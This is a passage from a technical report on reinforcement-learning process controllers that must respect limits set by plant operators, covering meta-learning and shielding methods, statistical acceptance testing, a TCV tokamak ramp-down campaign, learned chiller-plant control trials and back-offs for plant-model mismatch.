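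Kwon and colleagues prove that the margin between budget and predicted cost can shrink from one step to the next by no more than the errors in the cost estimate and the predicted next state. They state that this is not a guarantee for the whole run, since the check can still select an action with a negative margin. The table compares the checked policy with SCARED alone, with results averaged over a range of budgets.

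| Task | Change in total reward | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

The model's predictions were least accurate on HalfCheetah, which may have made the check too cautious. The checked policy stayed within most budgets and exceeded only those near zero, where even a small error is enough to cause a violation. A limit such as "never above 80 °C" corresponds to a budget of exactly zero.

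The average also doesn't show when the costs occurred, which matters because low costs in later episodes wouldn't undo damage to a reactor in the first one. The checked policy initially had higher costs than SCARED on both Point and Car, and its costs were lower only from episode 3 onward with Point and episode 2 onward with Car. Kwon and colleagues require only that the average cost over all episodes stay within the budget, whereas SCARED's training applies the budget to each episode's expected cost.

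### Learning how the plant has changed

Process-control researchers have used meta-learning mainly for changes in the plant. McClement, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers*, trained a recurrent network to tune PI controllers, which are PID controllers without the rate-of-change term. They simulated processes of this form:

G(s) = K·e^(−θs)/(τs + 1)

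The gain K determines how far the output eventually moves for a given change in input, the time constant τ determines how quickly it moves, and θ is the delay before it starts to move. During training, K and τ were sampled from 0.25 to 1, and θ from 0 to τ. The network receives the present error, the accumulated error and the controller's two tuning parameters, and returns adjustments to those parameters. It never receives K, τ or θ. As in the tokamak study, only the value function receives them, and only during training.

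McClement and colleagues examined the network's memory, a list of 100 numbers, to see what it had learned. Two combinations of those numbers accounted for 98% of the variation between processes, and they corresponded to the gain and the time constant. The second form of meta-learning had in effect produced the description that the third form computes explicitly. At the start of an episode, the memory matched a high-gain process, which calls for small adjustments until more data arrive. Such a cautious first assumption would also be useful near a limit.

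The simulation changed the setpoint every 11 time units. For fast processes with a high gain, both tuning parameters came within 10% of their final values after one setpoint change, or about 10 time units. Slow processes with a low gain took 13 changes, or about 140 units, although their tuning was already reasonable after the first change. If a time unit is an hour, 140 units is almost six days.

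The network also adapted to process changes during operation. When τ rose from 0.4 to 1.0, the mean squared error after a setpoint change was 0.006, compared with 0.0673 for fixed tuning. The paper calls this a 100-fold improvement, but its figures give a factor of 11. When the gain suddenly doubled, the error was 0.0032 instead of 0.0290. McClement and colleagues also report good performance on a simulated two-tank system, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems* (2022) covers processes with more complicated dynamics. The training objective for the PI tuner includes the tracking error and the size of the adjustments, but no limit on any process variable.

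Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, do include safety, and they use the third form. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of fixed functions that it learned beforehand:

predicted next state = Σᵢ bᵢ·gᵢ(x, u)

During operation, the software fits the weights bᵢ to recent data by least squares, which is quick and requires no network retraining. The policy receives the weights as its description of the plant. In a simple reactor model, one function might be the coolant flow, and its weight would shrink as deposits built up on the cooling surface.

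A shield uses the same predictions. When the robot comes near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each would take the robot. It subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors from each predicted distance to the obstacle, and rejects any action for which the result is zero or less. If it rejects every action, it picks the one with the best score.

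In simulated robot tasks, training varied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction between 0.3 and 1.7. Tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and included more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training term that discourages unsafe actions, consistently balanced reward and safety well, even compared with methods that received the true physical values. It increased running time by 5% to 45%.

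Kwon and colleagues bound the long-run share of steps that violate a constraint by δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that a prediction misses by more than its margin and ε reflects how often the shield finds no safe action. With their target δ of 2%, an ε of 10% would give a bound of 11.8% of steps, so the result is useful only where safe actions are nearly always available.

### The price of learning by trial

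A controller shouldn't have to discover a limit that the operator states. Suppose a policy isn't told the cap on u1 and only receives a penalty when it exceeds the cap. If it raises u1 in steps of 0.1 and receives no penalty up to 1.4, the cap could be anywhere above that. A penalty at 1.5 shows that the cap is between 1.4 and 1.5, but by then chiller 1 has exceeded it. Similarly, finding an 80 °C limit requires heating the reactor above 80 °C, which is what the operator wanted to prevent.

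Trials also take plant time. If a unit needs four hours to settle after each change, ten trial episodes take 40 hours, and SCARED's 20 to 50 episodes would take 80 to 200 hours. An operator who limits a machine until the night shift would lift the limit long before the controller had adapted. In-service multiplier updates have the same problem.

A meta-learned starting point would be more useful in a simulator, where the engineer could enter the new limit, run the gradient steps at no risk to the plant, and deploy the adapted policy within minutes if few steps are enough. This could work even for a limit that has no reserved input, such as a new rate limit, because the limit is applied through the simulated penalty. But it would require an accurate simulator and a check of the new policy before use. Khattar and colleagues' bound suggests that the meta-learned starting point would help little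 if the training tasks included nothing similar to a rate limit.

### Stating the limit and inferring the plant

Meta-learning is easier to justify when the policy receives the limit as an input and only has to infer how the plant behaves. Suppose a reactor's temperature rises by 0.5 °C per minute and the coolant takes two minutes to stop the rise. The policy has to start cooling at least 1 °C below the limit. If deposits lengthen the delay to five minutes, it has to start at least 2.5 °C below. A policy with a fixed response could always keep a 2.5 °C margin, but this wastes production while the cooling surface is clean. A policy that infers the delay could adjust the margin as the plant changes.

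The policy can infer the delay from ordinary operation at 70 °C, without going near the limit, but the plant's temperature has to vary. McClement and colleagues found that their tuner's speed depended on how much the setpoint changed, and the policy can learn little about the delay from a reactor that has held one temperature for a week. A new limit may also push the plant into conditions where it responds differently, as with the pump that delivers no water at half speed. The policy would then have to approach those conditions slowly enough to update its estimate along the way.

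Training for this would combine randomized limits and plant parameters with a policy that has memory. Wang and colleagues did part of this when they varied both the limits and the physics in training their tokamak policy. But randomization alone can produce a policy that just leaves a larger margin for every plant. The table shows what the meta-learning studies varied.

| Method | What varied between tasks | Limit given as an input |
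|---|---|---|
| Meta-safe reinforcement learning | Rewards, dynamics and probably thresholds | None |
| SCARED, with or without the added check | Goals, obstacles, target speeds and budget | Cost budget |
| Adaptive shield | Physical parameters and obstacles | None, with the cost limit always zero |
| PI tuner | Gain, time constant and delay | None |

None of these studies tests adaptation to a new constraint limit and changed dynamics together. SCARED accepts a new budget and adapts to goals, obstacles and speeds, but not to changed dynamics. The adaptive shield infers changed dynamics under a fixed cost limit. All four methods were tested only in simulation.

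The adaptive shield may be the easier of the two to extend, because it calculates the distance to an obstacle with an explicit formula. For a reactor, an engineer could replace that distance with L minus the predicted temperature, and an operator could then change L at any time. The policy would also need L as an input, or it might keep proposing actions that the shield rejects. The shield would also have to predict further ahead. Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps, because errors accumulate over longer horizons. With one-minute steps and a five-minute coolant delay, every candidate action would lead to the same predicted temperature, so the shield couldn't choose between them.

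## Testing obedience to limits the policy never saw

None of these training methods guarantees that a policy will obey a new limit, so whoever decides whether to use the policy in a plant has to rely on tests. A policy can pass a badly designed test without having learned to use its limit inputs.

### Which limits to hold out

Engineers usually test a neural network on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 caps on chiller 1 between 1 and 2.5, trains on 800 of them and tests on the other 200. On average, each test cap is only about 0.001 away from a training cap. Passing this test shows that the policy can interpolate, for example by handling a cap of 1.371 after training on 1.370.

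In their check on SCARED, Kwon and colleagues drew the new target speeds for HalfCheetah and Ant from the same range as the training speeds, so these two tasks tested only interpolation. The other three tasks moved the obstacles to the edges, which was a harder test.

To test more than interpolation, the engineer must keep whole regions out of training. For example, a chiller policy might be meant to handle caps on u1 of at least 1.2 and loads from 2.5 to 3.5.

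| What is new | Kept out of training | Example test |
|---|---|---|
| Value inside the range | Caps from 1.4 to 1.6 | Cap of 1.5, load of 3 |
| Combination | Caps below 1.7 with loads above 3.2 | Cap of 1.65, load of 3.4 |
| Value outside the range | Caps below 1.2 | Cap of 1.1, load of 3 |
| Limited variable | All caps on u2 | Cap of 0.8 on u2, load of 3 |
| Form of constraint | All rate limits | u1 may change by at most 0.2 per step |

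All five tests are feasible, and every limit in them changes the best action. (For cost budgets, Ni and colleagues' distance measure can show how far a new combination lies from the trained ones.)

The policy will probably fail the last two tests, because its training included nothing similar. It can still be acceptable if the operator's screen blocks such limits. If the policy fails at a cap of 1.1, the screen can also block caps below 1.2. Failing the tests in the first two rows is more serious, because operators will routinely set limits like those.

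The policy that goes into service should train on every limit that operators are likely to use, including those held out for testing. The engineer can therefore train one copy without the held-out regions, to test how well the training method generalizes, and a final policy with them. The final policy is a different network, so it needs its own test, with newly drawn limits from its whole range and slightly beyond.

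### Changing, lifting and refusing a limit

Many tests set a limit at the start of a run and never change it. An acceptance test should also tighten limits at random times, particularly during disturbances, when operators usually tighten them. A controller may easily keep a reactor below a new limit of 80 °C if the temperature is steady at 70 °C, but it may fail if the temperature is 79 °C and rising.

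Lifting a limit needs a separate test. When the operator removes a cap of 1.5, chiller 1 should return to 2 and the power should fall from 6.75 to 6. A policy that stays at 1.5 uses 12.5% more power than necessary but breaks no limit, so a test that counts only violations would miss the problem. The risk of this is greatest for controllers that keep state from earlier steps, such as a policy with memory or one with a Lagrange multiplier that is still falling. Tightening and lifting the same cap ten times in one run would show whether the response drifts.

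The engineer should also enter infeasible limits, such as caps of 1.2 on u1 and 1.5 on u2 at a load of 3. Some tests should raise the load until a limit that the software has already accepted becomes infeasible. The engineer should exclude these runs from the violation rate, because no controller could satisfy the limits, but should record which limit the controller violated and whether the operator received a warning.

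### What to measure

Suppose a reactor has a temperature limit of 80 °C. In ten test runs, one policy stays below the limit nine times and reaches 90 °C once. Another policy reaches 81 °C every time. Both exceed the limit by an average of 1 °C, but if an automatic shutdown triggers at 85 °C, only the first policy would trigger it. The average doesn't show this difference, and neither does the share of runs with a violation, which is 10% for the first policy and 100% for the second. A test therefore needs several measures of violation.

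| Measure | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Share of runs with any violation | A low average can hide a few bad runs |
| Largest excess | The share counts 80.1 °C and 95 °C equally |
| Time in violation | A short overshoot and a six-hour one can have the same peak |
| Recovery time after a change | The operator has to know how long a new limit takes to work |
| Lost production | A policy that shuts the plant down can satisfy most limits |

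Recovery time should run from the operator's change until the plant is inside the limit and stays there, because a reactor can dip below 80 °C and rise again. For the chillers, lost production has to include any cooling that the building didn't receive.

Anyone reporting a violation rate also has to state what it counts. Brandner and Lucia tested controllers on a simulated chemical batch process from 50 new starting conditions. The agent that controlled the process directly violated constraints in 1.54% of all states. If the batches were equally long, those states could all have been in one batch, which would then have spent 77% of its time in violation, or they could have been spread over all 50. The share of batches with a violation could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

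Engineers should also decide before the test how large an excess over the limit to ignore. A simulator provides the true temperature, so the test should use that instead of the noisy reading the policy receives. It should also check the temperature between control steps, where it could otherwise miss a short peak.

### Two controllers for comparison

Comparing the policy with two other controllers makes its test results easier to judge. One is an optimizer that receives the limit and has an exact model of the simulator. The other is the same policy without the limit, with its flag off and its cap at the loosest value.

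The second comparison shows whether the test was difficult enough. If the policy violates a limit in 4% of runs with the limit as an input and in 5% without it, the policy would rarely have violated the limit anyway, so the 4% is little evidence of obedience. If the rate without the input is 90%, a rate of 4% with it is good evidence that the policy uses the input.

The optimizer shows what was possible. For a cap of 1.5, it finds a power of 6.75, so a policy that obeys the cap at 7.5 uses about 11% more power than necessary. If the optimizer breaks the same limit as the policy, that limit is probably infeasible. Bloor and colleagues include such an optimizer in *PC-Gym* and call the difference between its total reward and the policy's the optimality gap. On their reactor, the policy with the violation penalty had a gap of 0.016, which they interpret as a sign that it could be less cautious.

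The optimizer also receives disturbances in advance, so part of the gap may be due to information that no real controller has. In a test of runtime constraints, it should receive each new limit at the same moment as the policy. If it receives the limit earlier, it can start cooling beforehand, and even a perfect policy will look slow. For the crystallizer in *PC-Gym*, the optimizer plans only two steps ahead in a 30-step episode, so it may fall short of the best possible result.

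### How many runs

A policy that violates its limits in 5% of runs has a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of passing 59 independent runs. If all 59 runs pass, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 runs, all of which must pass, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) describes the same approach as common in the nuclear industry, which uses it to put an upper bound on the results of safety simulations.

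Whether a 1% violation rate is low enough depends on how often operators change limits. With one change per day, that rate allows three or four violations per year. Showing that there will be fewer than one violation in ten years would take about 11,000 runs without a violation.

A longer test can allow a few violations. To show a violation rate below 5%, the engineer needs 93 runs with at most one violation, 124 with at most two, or 153 with at most three. The engineer has to choose the test length before starting. An engineer who sees one violation in 59 runs and then adds 34 more to try to pass the 93-run test would accept a policy with a 5% violation rate about 7.5% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

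The same problem arises when engineers choose among many candidates. Brandner and Lucia compared 58 agents during tuning, and only two violated constraints in less than 5% of states. If 58 policies each failed in 5% of runs, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would pass a 59-run test. The engineer should use one set of runs to choose the policy and another to test it.

Each result applies only to the distribution of limits in the test. If 30 of 299 runs combine tight caps with high loads and all 299 pass, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% overall, but only that it is below 9.5% for those combinations. Each group of limits the supplier claims the policy can handle therefore needs its own 299 runs. With five groups, each tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one claim is wrong could be as high as 25%. Raising the confidence to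 99% for each group keeps this chance below 5% but takes 459 runs per group, or 2,295 in total.

The runs must also be independent, so each one needs new limits, a new starting state and new plant parameters. The count restarts if the engineer retrains the policy.

### Searching for the worst limits

Eight limits at three levels each (loose, medium and tight) make 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and 299 random runs cover at most 4.6% of them. Adding three levels each for the load, the starting temperature and the time of the change raises the number to 177,147. Random runs will probably miss a failure that occurs only when all eight limits are tight, but a test that starts with the tightest limits would find it in the first run.

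*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) proposes a method that first tests the values an engineer expects to be hardest, then spreads further tests evenly by placing each one far from those already done. For example, after tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next one goes near 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, rather than at 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, which is only 0.2 from its neighbours. With several variables, the method fills in one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest untested gap.

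The method cut testing effort by over 50% compared with random testing. Lin and colleagues found that some failures formed large blocks and others were isolated points. They also cite evidence that an agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one, so testing only the tightest limits isn't enough.

They also explain why reward is a poor guide for finding failures in a well-trained policy. In one of their tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, every successful run earned the same reward. A search over limits can instead use the smallest distance to the limit during each run. A run that peaks at 79.8 °C under a limit of 80 °C succeeds, but its small margin helps guide the search. The search also has to subtract the amount by which the optimizer exceeds the limit from the amount by which the policy does. Otherwise it will mostly find infeasible limits, since these produce the largest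 violations.

When simulator runs are slow, a learned model can help select which ones to run. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, trained such a model on an agent's training log. Given a new test configuration, it predicts several possible episodes step by step, including the agent's actions, and estimates the chance of failure. Only the most promising configurations are run in the real simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, the best versions of DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the strongest earlier method on a parking task, 22% more on a walking-robot task and 79% more on a driving task.

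Xu and colleagues also warn against relying on old results, because a training log records failures of earlier versions of the agent that the final version may have corrected. When they reran 4,547 parking configurations with the final agent, it passed 71 that were recorded as failures and failed 20 that were recorded as successes. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. A search that starts from known failures can also find the same failures again, so they counted only new ones.

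Neither study varied an operator's limits, so the savings may differ for a process controller. Failures found by a search can't be counted in the violation rate, because the search deliberately selects bad cases. Random runs are used to estimate how often the policy fails, while the search is used to find out how badly it can fail. If the engineer retrains the policy on the failures found, they have to repeat both tests from the start.

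### Signs that the policy misuses its limit inputs

A quick check before any long test is to hold the plant's state constant, change only the limit and record the action. The table shows the actions four policies might send to chiller 1 at a load of 3.

| Cap on u1 | Correct | Ignores the cap | Reacts to loose caps | Receives caps clipped at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
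| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the action never changes, the policy ignores the limit. The likely causes are training limits that rarely bind or software that fills in the limit input incorrectly. If the action changes when a loose limit moves, the policy has learned a spurious dependence. This dependence breaks no cap in this example, but it wastes some power and makes the policy's response to new limits harder to predict. More training with loose limits may help. If the action stops changing below a certain cap, the engineer should first check whether the software clips the input.

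For a temperature limit, the check only works near the limit, because a reactor at 50 °C shouldn't respond when the limit changes from 80 to 75 °C. The engineer can also compare two complete runs with the same disturbances but different limits. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test in their sensitivity analysis of the tokamak policy.

Another warning sign is a policy that obeys each limit on its own but not several at once. Suppose it satisfies each of eight limits in 99% of runs when that limit is imposed alone. If the failures are independent, it should satisfy all eight together in about 92% of runs. A result of 60% means the limits interfere with one another. The optimizer can show whether the combinations were infeasible. If they weren't, training probably included too few such combinations.

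### New patients under the same limits

A policy can also fail on a new plant even when the limits are familiar. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this on simulated diabetes patients. The controller recommends insulin doses and meals to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Patients respond differently to insulin, as reactors may to coolant, and the controller can't observe these differences directly.

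They compared eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms across three treatment settings and three age groups. Each policy trained on one patient in one-day episodes. They then tested it without retraining on nine other patients for seven simulated days. The aim was to keep glucose in range more than 80% of the time, with a risk index below 5. (The index penalizes dangerously high and low values, the low ones more heavily.)

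Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient, with glucose in range 83 to 89% of the time. No algorithm met both targets on new patients. For the seven, time in range fell to between 74 and 78%, which is two to three more hours outside the range per day, and the risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth algorithm was already poor on the training patient, with 37% time in range, and changed little on new patients.

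Training on a single patient is a severe test, and policies trained on many patients might have done better. But the limits were the same throughout, so testing new limits on an unchanged simulator would have missed these failures. An acceptance test should therefore vary the limits alone, then the plant alone, then both together. If the policy passes the first two tests and fails the third, the likely cause is a tighter limit on a plant that responds more slowly than expected.

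Kwon and colleagues judged the results by medical measures rather than by the cost used in training, which also penalized frequent interventions. They then added a shield that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead and discourages actions likely to take it out of range. For patients with type 2 diabetes who use an insulin pump, the shield raised time in range by up to 14 percentage points.

For patients without a pump, however, three of the eight algorithms gained 0.7 to 4.5 points while the patients' glucose varied more. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose by 4.4 to 5.5 points. A plant controller could likewise keep the temperature within a limit for more of the time while making it swing more, and the share of time within the limit wouldn't show this. All of these results come from simulation.

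### What existing process simulators can test

*PC-Gym* has much of what such a test needs, including several chemical processes, the optimizer for comparison and a record of violations. Setpoints and disturbances can change during a run, but in the reactor example the temperature limits are two fixed numbers that the user enters when creating the simulation. An engineer can test a new limit by creating a new simulation, but changing a limit during a run would need extra code.

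It is also well suited to tests just outside the training range. Inside the range, Bloor and colleagues measured optimality gaps of 77 for one policy and 139 for the other. With a feed at 375 K, just outside it, the first policy's gap rose to 525 and the second's to 408, so the first was no longer the better of the two. But they trained every algorithm with the same random seed, so repeated runs show how much one trained policy's results vary, not how much they would change after retraining.

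Chervonyi and colleagues' cooling simulator can reproduce faults that a plant operator would recognize. It can freeze a sensor's reading or make it drift, stop a control from responding, or change the equipment's behaviour during a run. Freezing a temperature sensor is a particularly useful test because a policy that relies on the distance to a temperature limit will act on a measured distance that no longer changes.

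Crossing a hard limit ends the run, so the simulator can't show how long the policy would have taken to recover or how far the excess would have grown. Recovery tests would have to use soft limits. The published runs lasted only ten five-minute steps, too short to include the two-hour switching rule of the real cooling plants.

The simulator is also slow, taking about ten seconds to compute each step. At that rate, an eight-hour shift takes 16 minutes, 299 shifts take about 80 hours on one machine, and five groups of 459 shifts take over 25 days. The code isn't public, and Chervonyi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks of the simulator's accuracy were not exhaustive. An engineer whose plant has a detailed but slow simulator like this one could search for the worst limits with a faster model, then use the slow one only to confirm those failures and estimate the violation rate.

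## Using such a policy on a real plant

A policy that passes these tests has stayed within new limits in a simulator, but a real plant never behaves exactly like its simulator. Some evidence about physical equipment comes from a fusion experiment, two cooling plants and a vendor of refinery controllers. None of these accounts includes a test that measured how a trained policy responded when an operator changed a limit during a run. They do show what makes learned controllers break their limits outside simulation, and how engineers contained the damage.

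### Ramp-downs on the TCV tokamak

The simulation study of tokamak ramp-downs proposed that operators enter their limits, have software design a complete schedule, and then check the schedule before using it. Researchers later tried a version of this on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* reports on nine shots, or runs of the machine, from a 2024 campaign.

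The trained policy took only time as input, so it produced a fixed schedule for the plasma current, the heating power and two measures of the plasma's shape. The team programmed each schedule into TCV's existing control system before the shot, so no learned policy ran in closed loop. They considered this approach easier to apply to safety-critical machines than real-time control by reinforcement learning, which earlier fusion work had used.

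The policy was trained on a simulator that combined simple physical equations with small neural networks. The simulator was fitted to 311 earlier ramp-downs and validated on 131 others. Only five shots, all with incomplete ramp-downs, came from the high-pressure, high-density conditions planned for the test. The simulator could run about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics card, so the software could try each schedule on many variations of the plasma.

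For the last four shots, the users set these limits:

| Limited quantity | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald fraction (density relative to an empirical maximum) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Inverse safety factor (twist of the field lines near the edge) | 0.313 | 0.5 |
| Poloidal beta (pressure relative to the field of the plasma current) | 1.75 | None |
| Vertical growth rate (how fast a vertical drift of the plasma grows) | 750 per second | None |

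Breaking a hard limit reduced the reward by 50 times as much as breaking a soft one. The penalty applied only when the probability of a violation exceeded 5%, because a schedule that stayed within every limit in every simulated case would have been too slow.

The unoptimized schedule had twice ended in a disruption at about 80,000 amperes, with 4 kilojoules still stored in the plasma. The team aimed to reduce these to 40,000 amperes and 0.5 kilojoules. The first optimized shot reached that goal before disrupting, but an old software fault had made the plasma's position hard to control, and the team spent two more shots fixing it.

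The next shot failed because the gap between the plasma and the wall differed slightly from the plan, a cause that matters more for process control. The difference raised the vertical growth rate about tenfold, and the plasma drifted vertically and disrupted. In simulation, the gap had always matched the plan. The team added gap errors to the simulator and designed a new schedule. A later shot had similar errors without a large rise in the growth rate.

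On the last day, the team ran two shots at the usual 140,000 amperes and two at 170,000, a level for which they had no ramp-down data. In all four, the current fell below the goal. One of the high-current shots lost heating power and began with an instability that the simulator didn't model, but still ended without a disruption. This is evidence that the method can extrapolate slightly to a new operating point, though not to a new limit.

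The plasma ended with significantly less stored energy than in five earlier shots. The reduction in current was significant only when the team left out the two debugging shots. The team urges caution because the samples are so small, and notes that the schedules were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones.

A new limit required a new schedule. Retraining the simulator and redesigning the schedule took less than ten hours, fast enough to do between experimental days but not during a shift. The limits probably changed during the project. An earlier conference abstract by Wang, Pau and colleagues, *Ramp-down Trajectory Optimization with Robustness to Physics Uncertainty with Reinforcement Learning*, lists a limit on internal inductance but none on the vertical growth rate. Redesigning the schedule each time allows limits on new variables,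 whereas a frozen policy could not accept a limit on a variable for which it has no input.

### Two cooling plants under learned control

In 2022, Luo and colleagues reported three-month closed-loop trials. DeepMind and Google ran them with Trane on the chiller plants of a university and of a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days. To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, so savings against a typical plant might be larger.

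As described earlier, this controller had no policy network. Every five minutes, it went through these steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all within the limits on the settings themselves.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited measurement would reach in the next 15 minutes.
3. Reject any combination whose predicted measurements come too close to a limit.
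4. Usually choose the remaining combination with the best energy score, but 5% of the time try a promising one whose effects are less certain.

To decide whether a prediction is "too close" to an upper limit in the third step, the controller adds the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions to their mean and compares the sum with the limit. If the limit is 45 °F and the mean prediction is 44.6 °F, a standard deviation of 0.2 °F gives 44.8 °F, which passes, while 0.5 °F gives 45.1 °F, which fails. The safety margin is wider where the networks have seen less data and disagree more.

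The limit appears only in this comparison. If a site manager lowered it from 45 to 44 °F, the controller could apply the new value at the next step without retraining. Some of the real limits included values that the managers chose and could change, but Luo and colleagues don't report how well the plant followed such a change. Their design is also closer to predictive control with a learned model than to a trained policy. They say they chose it partly because it's difficult to build a policy network whose outputs satisfy so many limits.

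The learned controller kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Separate hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch only once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The rule-based controller was in control by default, and the learned one took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the learned one broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or produced no settings because of a software fault or conflicting limits. DeepMind, Google or Trane could also end its control at any time. Trane then had to flip the switch again before the learned controller could resume. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could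 change a setting before passing it to the equipment.

### A vendor's description of refinery control

Imubit's claim that refinery operators set bounds on its neural-network controller in real time is still the closest to this report's subject, but its undated product page gives no test results. According to the page, Imubit's staff use the company's own design platform to define and update the manipulated variables, the constraints and the objective. Before the controller takes over, the plant's team can view its predicted moves for past periods and run what-if scenarios.

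This division suggests that operators can change the thresholds of existing limits but must go through the vendor to add a new kind of limit. It is also unclear from the description how the system applies a bound that an operator enters. The network might receive the bound as an input and adjust all its settings, or other software might cut off the network's output at the bound, as in the chiller example that left the building short of cooling.

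A buyer could check whether the control system accounts for a changed bound on a manipulated variable by asking for plant records from the hour before and the hour after a change. If the other manipulated variables moved to compensate, something in the control system accounted for the new bound. The records would also show how often the plant exceeded it.

### Why obedience can fail on the plant

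*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the factors that have limited what reinforcement learning has achieved. Even a small simulator error matters for a policy that has to obey limits, because the best setting is often exactly at the limit.

Sensors can also be wrong. If a thermometer reads 1 °C low, a policy can hold the reactor at 81 °C while the screen shows 80 °C, and no alarm will sound. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own outlet sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. The 45 °F limit applied to the supply pipe, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F.

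That worked only while the difference lasted. If a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47 °F would have produced water at 47 °F, 2 degrees over the limit, until the controller learned the new relationship. The records show a sudden jump in readings after a recalibration. The controller retrained daily on all the data it had accumulated, so old readings could keep influencing it for some time.

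Equipment performance also changes over time. Scale and dirt make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. A policy trained on a clean chiller may break a limit when the chiller is dirty, and if it is adjusted for the dirt, it may be too cautious after cleaning.

Another source of error is the time between decisions. With a five-minute control step, a reactor that warms by 0.5 °C per minute gains 2.5 °C before the controller can react again. Luo and colleagues allowed each decision to take up to another minute, which would add up to 0.5 °C.

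Some important quantities have no sensor. Two reactors may both be at 79 °C, but the one with more unreacted material will heat up faster. A policy that receives only the current temperature will choose the same coolant flow for both. Including recent history in the policy's input can help if the two reactors have already behaved differently.

A new limit can also push the plant into conditions that its records don't cover, as with the pump at half speed. Luo and colleagues had a related problem when they first trained their networks on records from the rule-based controller, which had kept many settings constant. The networks made accurate predictions on those records, but the predictions often didn't depend on the settings at all, because the weather and the load explained most of the variation.

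The average prediction error didn't reveal this fault, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests that changed one setting at a time. For example, they moved a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected from the data and from expert knowledge. They also reduced the networks' inputs to those that mattered. Eventually they trained only on data from the learned controller's operation, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

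### A back-off for the motor current

Suppose an operator limits the motor current of chiller 1 to 1.5. In the simulator, the current equals u1, so the limit caps u1 at 1.5. On the real machine, the current is 1.1·u1. If a policy that obeys the limit perfectly in simulation sends u1 = 1.5, the real motor draws 1.65. The usual remedy for this plant-model mismatch is a back-off, which gives the controller a tighter limit than the real one.

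To keep the real current at 1.5, the policy must receive a threshold of 1.5/1.1 = 1.364. Chiller 2 then supplies 1.636, and the power rises from 6.75 to 7.21, or about 7%. The table shows the same calculation for other limits at a load of 3.

| Limit on current | Current without back-off | Threshold with back-off | Power without back-off | Power with back-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.20 | 1.909 | 6.00 | 6.02 |
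| 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.364 | 6.75 | 7.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.091 | 7.92 | 8.48 |
| 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.955 | 8.71 | Infeasible |

A limit of 2.1 doesn't bind in the simulator, because the best setting is 2. On the plant, that setting draws 2.2 and breaks the limit, so the engineer can't skip the back-off just because a limit looks loose. The limit in the last row is feasible in the simulator but not on the plant, where chiller 1 has to supply at least 1 and so draws at least 1.1.

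An engineer can estimate the factor of 1.1 before anyone sets a limit, because the ammeter reads 2.2 at the usual setting of 2. The estimate may be less accurate at other settings, and it will need updating as the machine ages. If the factor rises to 1.15, a threshold of 1.364 gives a current of 1.57, which is over the limit again.

The factor is also uncertain. Suppose it is normally distributed around 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold of 1.364 would then break the limit half the time. To keep within the limit with 99% probability, the threshold must allow for a factor of 1.17, which lowers it to 1.282 and raises the power to 7.55. More than 40% of the total increase over 6.75 then comes from not knowing the factor exactly, so measuring it more precisely would save electricity.

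### Computing back-offs from simulated runs

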